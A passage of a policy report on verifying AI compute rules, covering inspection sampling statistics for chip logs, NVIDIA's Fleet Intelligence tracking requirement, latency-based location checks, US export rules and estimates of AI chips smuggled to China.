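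Fleet size matters little if the violating share stays the same. If 1% of a million chips were in violation, 299 inspections would still be enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same reasoning to records of AI training and inference. If somebody alters 100 of 1,000 blocks of records, checking only ten blocks finds an altered one about 65% of the time.

The verifier has to derive d from the rule. At their peak 16-bit rate, 321 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and finding one of them among 10,000 chips with 95% probability would take 92 inspections. At 40% utilisation, the same run would need about 800 chips, and 36 inspections would be enough. As with unobserved capacity, it is safer to assume the peak rate.

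### What a clean sample supports

Suppose 294 inspections find no violation. The verifier can't conclude that there is none, but it can work out how large the violating share, p, could be before such a clean result became unlikely. Setting the chance of a clean result at 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For n = 294, the 95% upper limit is about 1%, or 100 chips. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) applies the same calculation to a monitoring tool that raised no false alarms in 144 checks. The upper limit on its false alarm rate is 2.06%, and the 3/n shortcut gives 2.08%.

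The 95% means that if at least 1% of the chips were in violation, at least about 95% of random samples this large would reveal a violation. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the operator is complying. To calculate that probability, the verifier needs a prior, a judgement of how likely compliance was before the inspections.

Suppose the operator either complied or broke the rule on exactly 100 chips. Let c be the prior probability that it complied and m the chance that the inspections would miss a violation, here 0.0498. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of compliance after a clean sample is

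c / [c + (1 − c)m].

A verifier who started with c at 50% ends at 95.3%, one who started at 90% ends at 99.4%, and one who started at 10% ends at 69%. The upper limit on the violating share is 1% in all three cases.

The answer also depends on which violation the verifier had in mind. If the alternative to compliance was a violation on only ten chips, 294 inspections would miss it 74% of the time, and a clean sample would raise the probability of compliance only from 50% to 57%. An inspectorate can avoid arguments about priors by reporting the upper limit and letting each government judge compliance for itself.

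### Why short violations are harder to catch

A chip used in a violation may hold no evidence of it, because it logs only occasionally. Shavit's worked example assumes an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. If snapshots occur at random at a rate of f per day, the chance that a chip logs at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−ft).

Suppose a rule bans all training on the 10,000 chips, and the operator trains a model on 100 of them. The verifier carries out one round of inspections after the run ends.

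| Length of the run | Chance that a participating chip logged it | Inspections for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.5% | About 3,100 |
| 7 days | 50% | About 580 |
| 30 days | 95% | About 310 |
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 294 |

A long run also overlaps with more rounds of inspection. If the verifier draws 100 chips at random every month, the first round has a 62% chance of catching a run that has been going for 30 days. If the run continues for 90 days, three rounds together have a 95% chance. A one-day run leaves evidence on only about ten chips, so one round has a 9% chance of catching it and three rounds together have a 25% chance. The 25% figure assumes that the logs stay on the chips. An inspector who could see only what a chip was doing during the visit would have at most one round in which to catch a one-day run.

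An operator can't avoid detection just by finishing a run faster. Using 3,000 chips for one day instead of 100 for thirty days would do the same amount of computation but leave evidence on about 285 chips instead of 95. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps, because the run lasts through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that this lowers a 90% detection probability by less than 5%, even if the run takes a hundred times as long.

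The number of inspections therefore depends mainly on the total computation in the run. When the run uses a small share of the chips, Shavit's formula reduces to

inspections per year ≈ 365 × ln[1/(1 − p)] × N / [K × (1 − e^(−fT))].

Here p is the desired detection probability, K is the number of chip-days the run needs at full speed, and T is the number of days between rounds. Shavit gives results for H100s, with p at 90% and T at 30 days:

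| Training run to catch | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Projected model, 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

The middle row is close to the EU threshold, and for the running example's 10,000 chips the formula gives about 77 inspections a year. Shavit also considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in that world would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

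### If 5% of the chips are missing from the list

All these figures assume a complete list of chips. Suppose the operator owns 10,000 chips but 500 are not on the list. If the 100 violating chips were scattered at random, about 95 would be on the list, and 294 inspections would still have a 95% chance of finding one. But the operator may know which chips are unlisted and use only those for the violation, in which case the detection probability is zero even if the verifier inspects all 9,500 chips on the list.

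The upper limit on the share of the fleet in violation also rises, from 1% to about 6%, because after 294 clean inspections about 95 listed chips and all 500 unlisted ones could still be in violation. More inspections would reduce the possible violations among listed chips but not among the unlisted ones, which could together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight months at their peak rate.

Inspections can expose a false entry on the list, because the operator has to produce a chip with the right serial number, but they can't reveal that a chip was left off. Shavit proposes tracking every new chip from the factory to its owner, but many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the security features the design needs, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

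Exempting some chips from logging leaves a similar gap. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as climate simulation, so some chips would have to run without the logging firmware. If the operator chooses which 500 chips to exempt, the calculation is the same as if 500 chips were missing.

### If the operator can predict the sample

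An operator who knows which chips the verifier will inspect can avoid using them for the violation. Partial knowledge is almost as damaging. If the operator learns the serial numbers of 264 of the 294 chips to be inspected before the run, only the other 30 inspections can detect the violation, and the detection probability falls from 95% to about 27%.

Logs make the sample easier to protect because the verifier can draw it after the work is over. Nguyen and colleagues ensure this order by having the operator commit to its records before the random numbers for the draw exist. On a chip, the logged hash is the commitment. If the firmware can't alter or delete old hashes, an operator who later learns the sample can't remove the evidence without tampering with the chip.

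### If inspectors miss what is in front of them

Suppose an inspector who examines a violating chip recognises the violation with probability q. If misses are independent across chips, the chance that the whole sample misses the violation is about (1 − qd/N)^n, and the upper limit after a clean sample rises from 3/n to 3/(qn). If q is 0.5, 294 inspections detect a violation on 100 chips 77% of the time, and the verifier would need about 590 inspections to get back to 95%.

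Misses are unlikely to be independent, though. If 100 chips trained one model, the same transcript has to explain all their snapshots, and a false transcript that passes for one chip will probably pass for the rest. In the extreme case, the detection probability is

q × [1 − (1 − d/N)^n],

which can never exceed q. With q at one half, 294 inspections give 48%, and inspecting all 10,000 chips gives 50%.

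Verifiers can raise this ceiling with a different kind of test, but not with more inspections. Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, since the operator has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests verifiers will run on it. Cankaya proposes keeping old records so that verifiers can re-examine them with better software. No one yet knows how high q would be for a large model, because the experiments so far used small models and attacks the researchers already knew.

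Inspections can also flag an honest operator. Nguyen and colleagues' system rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. At that rate, 294 inspections of different honest runs would produce about 13 false accusations. A verifier would need about 3,000 tests on honest runs, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an honest operator would have a one-in-four chance of at least one false accusation in 294 such inspections.

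## Nvidia's chip inventory and location service

Random inspection depends on an up-to-date list of chips, their owners and their locations. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, which keeps an inventory of an operator's GPUs and estimates where they are, could supply part of that list between inspections. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that some cloud companies outside the United States will have to use it.

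The purpose is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved chips there through other countries. The verifier here is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export rules. It wants to know where the chips are and who can use them.

### From an option to a requirement

NVIDIA introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. Customers install a program called an agent on their own servers, and the agent sends measurements to NVIDIA's cloud platform. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the customer can then view its whole fleet, one site or a single server. The agent can't switch a GPU off or change how it runs. Jacobs expected the tool to do little against smuggling because operators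 could decline to use it.

The software became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Only the two newer generations get attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity and configuration.

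In early November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia learned that they had to enrol in the service to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Participation remained voluntary for everyone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to "neocloud" providers, companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI, everywhere outside the United States. NVIDIA described the change as part of an effort to strengthen oversight of how customers around the world buy, deploy and access its technology. NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

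### Who has to use it, and what officials would see

The requirement doesn't apply to neoclouds in the United States, or to companies anywhere that buy GPUs for their own use. TecnoAndroid found no start date in the announcement and no explanation of how audits would determine where a chip is. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing.

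News reports describe information that BIS can use in an audit, not a way for officials to track chips in real time. The reports differ on who would supply that information. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* reports that customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS, while TechRadar reports that NVIDIA does the verifying during BIS inspections. The difference matters because, according to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software as of early November. If the customer controls the records, BIS may see only what the customer hands over.

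NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that the announcement gives no total for comparison, so the percentage covered can't be calculated from it.

A rough range is still possible. "More than 100,000" probably means fewer than 200,000, since a company promoting the tool would have used the larger round number if it could. As for the total, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the company, said at a hearing on 3 December that NVIDIA had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Plans for South Korea alone involve more than 250,000 GPUs, according to Quiver Quantitative's summary of an NVIDIA press release. If Warren is right and most of the chips sold to China are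 still running, the world total is at least about a million.

| Assumed NVIDIA data-centre GPUs in use | Coverage if the tool covers 100,000 | Coverage if it covers 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 20% |
| 5 million | 2% | 4% |
| 10 million | 1% | 2% |

The first row depends on Warren's figure, and the other two totals are only illustrations. Coverage of the world's NVIDIA GPUs is therefore at most about 20%, and probably much lower, because China is only one of the company's markets.

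The possible range of coverage is even wider for the chips that the new requirement concerns, from zero to 100%. Coverage of foreign neoclouds is zero if all 100,000 GPUs belong to American customers who chose to install the software, and 100% if foreign neoclouds own all of them and have no other GPUs. NVIDIA could narrow this range considerably by publishing how many GPUs it has sold to foreign neoclouds and how many of those have reported in the past week.

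### How a reply establishes a distance

NVIDIA's software estimates location partly from network latency, the time that messages take to travel, as Tom's Hardware reported. NVIDIA hasn't said how it would use this in an audit, but a secure check of this kind generally works as follows:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker places a secret key in the chip and records the matching public key with the chip's serial number.
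2. Later, a server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign a report that includes the random number, and sends the report back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check the signature.

The random number prevents the operator from preparing a reply in advance or reusing an old one. The clock has to be on the verifier's server, because an operator could alter a time measured by software on its own machine. The signature shows which key signed the reply. Without attestation, the verifier can't establish this, so the 10,000 H100s in the running example could report a serial number and a location but couldn't prove either one in this way.

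Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Let T be the time between the server's question and the chip's answer, and let L be the length of the cable between them. The signal covers L twice, and equipment along the way adds some delay, w:

T = 2L/200 + w, so L = 100 × (T − w).

The verifier doesn't know w, but it can't be negative. The cable is also at least as long as the straight-line distance d. Therefore

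d ≤ L ≤ 100 × T.

If a reply takes 12 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, or anywhere else on the Chinese mainland coast.

Any added delay increases T and so loosens the bound. Suppose a chip sits in a permitted data centre in Malaysia, but a busy network stretches its reply to 30 milliseconds. The bound becomes 3,000 km, which includes Hong Kong, even though the chip hasn't moved. An operator that delays replies on purpose can make its chips look as if they might be farther away, but not closer. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted region but can't show that it has left.

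A verifier who knows that signing takes at least 2 milliseconds can subtract that time, which lowers the bound for a 12-millisecond round trip from 1,200 km to 1,000 km. Overestimating the signing time would make the bound too small and could exclude the chip's true location. The bound also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who can't be sure that the whole route is fibre should multiply T by 150 instead of 100.

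| Reply time | Bound if the route is fibre | Bound at the speed of light in a vacuum | Excludes Hong Kong, from a server in Singapore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the route is fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip is on the Vietnamese side. Ordinary network equipment can easily add enough delay to exceed that limit. More servers help, because each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip has to be inside all the circles.

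### What a valid reply leaves open

A valid reply shows that a particular key was used to answer from within a certain distance at a certain time. To conclude that the chip was there, the verifier has to assume that nobody has copied the key from it.

The reply contains no information about what the chip has been computing. The agent collects utilisation and other counters, but these have the weaknesses already described for readings that pass through an operator's software. The reply also does not identify the user. Trading Center describes an operator that rents a server to an authorised customer and later to somebody else. The server does not move, so every location check gives the same result.

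A chip's location between replies is also unknown. A chip that answers from near Singapore once a day could leave the region and return between replies, but the round trip would have to fit within 24 hours, leaving little time to do any work. A chip that answers once a month could be away for weeks.

Even a perfect physical count has the same weakness, because it establishes only that the chips were there on the day somebody counted them. In autumn 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for suspected smuggling. Tom's Hardware quotes him saying that NVIDIA had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, he said NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen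 Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### When a chip doesn't answer

A missing reply has several possible explanations, most of them innocent. The verifier should record it in a separate category instead of counting the chip as present or diverted.

| Why a chip may be silent | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The operator has put it in storage | An inspector finds it and reads its serial number |
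| It is in transit | Shipping records, then a reply from the new site |
| It is broken | The operator produces the chip or a record of its return to the maker |
| It has lost power or its network connection | It answers again, or an inspector finds it in its rack |
| Somebody has diverted it | Investigators find it elsewhere |

Suppose 10,000 chips are enrolled and 249 fail to respond one week. Based on the responses alone, anywhere from zero to 249 of those chips could have been diverted. If inspectors then find 180 of them in a warehouse, the range narrows to between zero and 69.

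The longer a chip stays silent, the more likely it is to have been smuggled. Imagine that 50 of the 10,000 chips have been smuggled and never respond, while 2% of the other 9,950 are silent in any given week for ordinary reasons. About one in five of the 249 silent chips has then been smuggled. If only 0.2% of the chips that haven't been smuggled stay silent for a whole month, about 70 chips are still silent at the end of it, and about 71% of those have been smuggled. These rates are invented. A verifier would need to measure the real ones on fleets it knows contain no smuggled chips, and do so for each type of site, since a company that stores many spare chips will have more silent ones.

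A verifier can avoid much of this uncertainty by making the operator responsible for resolving it. An agreement could, for example, give the operator two weeks to bring a silent chip back online or show it to an inspector. US practice already includes something similar. According to The Korea Times, Huang testified that NVIDIA's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. A blocked inspection is more informative than a missing reply, which could be due to a broken cable.

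Only enrolled chips can be silent in this sense, because nobody expects a reply from the others.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

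The measure wasn't yet law in early December 2026. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and the last lawmaker who needed to approve it did so on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The Act may not lead to reply-time checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, statements by the companies, and signals from the chips. These differ greatly as evidence, and a company's own statement adds little to the declaration a verifier is trying to check.

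*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written from a layperson's perspective, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It also allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or unannounced. Rehman objects that an operator could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. The earlier calculation for predictable samples supports this objection.

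### The rules on remote access

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. The Commerce Department addressed this in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from getting around existing export restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The rule applies to chips in a data centre anywhere in the world that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter that knows chips are going to such a data centre needs a licence. An operator also needs permission to start offering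 this access on chips it already has. Linked data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. It would take 760 H100s about five months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at their peak 16-bit rate, and more than a year at 40% utilisation. A customer just below the threshold could therefore complete a large training run, given enough time.

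Fleet Intelligence could help BIS check how many chips a data centre has. But whether the operator has crossed the threshold depends on who its customers are and how much capacity each can use, which only customer records can show. BIS therefore expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

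Operators that already provide access above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the US.

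The department is accepting comments on this interim rule until 19 January and may revise it. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department license remote access itself (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

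### The argument over tracking

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA told him privately that it could meet them. Newsroom America reports that the company never put this in writing and didn't respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account.

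NVIDIA has since required foreign customers to install software that reports location, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is still fair to call it "untested", because the 100,000 GPUs belong mostly or entirely to customers who had no reason to deceive the software. The replies from those GPUs give little indication of how well the software would work against an operator who had such a reason.

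NVIDIA had earlier resisted calls for tracking hardware, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware. Fleet Intelligence partly addresses the concern about secret tracking, because its code is public and customers install it themselves. It also has no kill switch, which Jacobs says NVIDIA left out to head off fears of backdoors. But customers' control over the agent weakens the evidence it provides, since an operator can stop it or interfere with what it sends.

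A Chinese buyer might have the same fear of backdoors, but Beijing's reported comments in November were about allegations of espionage at NVIDIA. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who dismissed the allegations as an attempt to smear China.

Exporters worry about lost sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new remote-access rules create extra work for honest customers who have already passed background checks, and could end up "vilifying an entire region". He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. Three American technology firms make a similar case for the Chip Security Act. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing NBC, reports that they wrote to congressional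 leaders arguing that more reliable verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. The firms develop tracking technology, so they would profit from the requirement.

The most serious technical objection is that somebody might copy a chip's key, and a valid reply would then no longer show where the original chip was. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly broken chips' security features. A verifier could detect some copies by checking whether the same key was used in two distant places at nearly the same moment. Unannounced site visits are a better check, because an inspector can look for the chip itself and compare its serial number with the record.

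## Chips and data centres that nobody has declared

Inventories like NVIDIA's include only enrolled chips. To estimate how many other chips exist, an observer has to compare what it can find from outside with an independent figure for the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has made this comparison using public sources.

### Coverage and the outside total

Epoch AI keeps a dataset of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that in early 2025 the dataset included 10–20% of the computing power in GPU clusters. Coverage differed greatly by chip and by company:

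| Chips or company | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | 18% |
| NVIDIA A100 | 12% |
| Google's own chips (TPUs) | Under 4% |
| NVIDIA chips designed for sale in China | About 2% |
| Meta | 43% |
| Microsoft | 20% |
| Amazon's cloud division | 10% |
| Apple | 0% |

These differences distort comparisons. If Meta and Amazon owned equal amounts of computing power, the dataset would list more than four times as much for Meta.

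Epoch AI could estimate the share of computing power its list of sites covers because chip sales are recorded separately in financial reports and company disclosures. The share is the computing power at listed sites divided by the computing power of all chips sold. If the sales total is too high, the estimated share will be too low.

A newer database from the same organisation covers large AI data centres. The sites in it had an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 44% by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres, is 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That interval implies that 21% to 70% of the world's AI computing power is at sites missing from the database.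 Most of those sites are probably not secret, because the researchers look for the largest sites first and concentrate on the United States.

### Sizing a site from pictures and permits

The researchers usually learn of a site from the news, a company statement or social media. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite pictures of the county, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to a known Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

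The cooling equipment also indicates the site's size, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. To get the number of chips at a site, they divide the electricity available for its computers by the power each chip needs. The researchers often don't know the type of chip, so they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

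Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some errors are larger. Its researchers estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts until they learned they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

They also expect to miss many sites under 100 megawatts. Some larger sites are hard to assess from above. For example, Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of its chips but have no obvious fans outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. The Omaha example is consistent with this, because the researchers learn which chips are inside a building mainly from documents and purchases, which an operator with something to hide would not supply.

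### GPUs on open monitoring pages

Lava, an Israeli security firm, found GPUs through monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet. Many operators run NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a program that publishes each GPU's model name, unique ID and utilisation on a page meant for the operator's own monitoring system. In October 2026, Lava reported 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs on open pages with internet addresses in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. They included 32 B300s, recent chips that exporters need a licence to send there.

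Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) gives a different figure for China, 1,967. It comes from four scans between March and May 2026, which found more than 12,000 GPUs worldwide, including 5,274 in the United States (44%) and 2,054 in Romania. If China had 4,724 of these GPUs, fewer than 100 would remain for all other countries. The larger figure therefore probably comes from a different count, but neither article explains the difference.

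Lava could find a GPU only if its operator ran this program, connected it to the public internet and didn't require a password. An operator hiding smuggled chips has good reason to avoid all three. B300s made up 0.7% of the GPUs Lava found in China, but their share of all NVIDIA chips there could be much higher or lower. The scan is better evidence that some B300s were on these networks than of how common they were, provided that the readings were genuine, which the pages carried no attestation to prove.

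An internet address identifies a connection to a network, and databases match addresses to likely places. Lava warned that an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware is somewhere else. Unlike a timed reply, which can rule out distant locations, an address can't rule out any. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* links the B300s to China Telecom, which also sells connections to others, so the chips may belong to one of its customers. Despite the word "Illegal" in that headline, Lava said its finding didn't establish a breach of export controls.

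Nearly 60% of the GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample reported zero utilisation when Lava read their pages. This could mean that 60% of them were never used, or that every GPU worked 40% of the time, at hours unrelated to the others'. Repeated scans could distinguish the two cases, because each GPU has a unique ID. In four scans at unrelated times, 60% of the GPUs would be idle every time in the first case, but only 13% (0.6⁴) in the second. The result would still apply only to GPUs on open pages, and these GPUs may include many in forgotten machines.

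### Chips made, minus chips located

Supply accounting starts from production instead of searching for individual machines:

remainder = chips made − chips located.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to subtract the chips with known owners from a world total of 20.2 million. They call the units chips, but the total is close to Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two. About 15.7 million have a known owner, which leaves 4.5 million. Of those, 1.12 million are listed as China's, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

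The remainder is much larger if "located" means somebody knows which building the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten used the earlier coverage figure of 15%, which leaves about 17.2 million H100-equivalents without a known site.

Much of this remainder is lawful. Private companies don't have to publish where they keep their chips, and a total based on past sales includes chips that have since failed or been scrapped. Many other chips are in transit or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters use about three months after it is sold. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest quarter makes up about a fifth of everything ever sold, or about 4 million of the 20.2 million.

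Errors also end up in the remainder. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 its researchers found they had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" owners. This inflated the category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power ever smuggled to China.

The remainder is especially sensitive to errors because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the 20.2 million and the 15.7 million could each be 5% too high or too low, the remainder could be anywhere from 2.7 million to 6.3 million.

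Diverted chips may not be counted among those without a known owner. Megaspeed, a customer suspected of smuggling, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), NVIDIA catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Sales records would assign all 136,000 to a known owner. Smugglers may have taken the other roughly 50,000, or they may have been in storage or at sites that NVIDIA didn't visit.

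### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. The estimate combines evidence about chips leaving lawful supply chains with evidence about chips on sale inside China.

For the first half, the researchers added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be false, some chips may never have reached China, and other smuggling has never come to light. In simplified form:

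smuggled = alleged × share that is true and arrived / share detected.

If every allegation were true and every chip arrived, the total would be about 350,000 chips at a detection rate of 80%, 1.1 million at 25% and 2.8 million at 10%. The researchers chose 25% as their central value, partly because of detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They consider rates from 10% to 80% plausible, though a note to the same report gives 10% to 60%. After discounts for doubtful allegations, this method gives 530,000 chips.

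They estimated the second half by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 dealers, but estimates of a dealer's yearly sales range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. They then raised the total to account for chips that never pass through a dealer, which they put at about 18%.

Two earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. The table uses the figures Epoch AI quotes.

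| Estimate | Period | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

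These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale method uses parts of the CNAS model. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, the other estimates probably contain the same error.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest US indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference could come from servers without restricted chips or from how the two countries classify goods.

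Researchers who count only documented cases get far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. These are minimum figures, because a search of purchase records misses buyers who kept their records private.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This figure isn't comparable with Epoch AI's figure of one third, because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be in lawful, declared data centres.

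### NVIDIA's half of one percent

In October 2026, an NVIDIA spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion amounted to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called smuggling a "nonfactor". The spokesperson also mentioned "tens of millions of GPUs" in approved countries. If the percentage is of 20 million GPUs, it comes to fewer than 100,000. The largest US indictment involves about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's estimate, so NVIDIA's figure for court cases may well be right.

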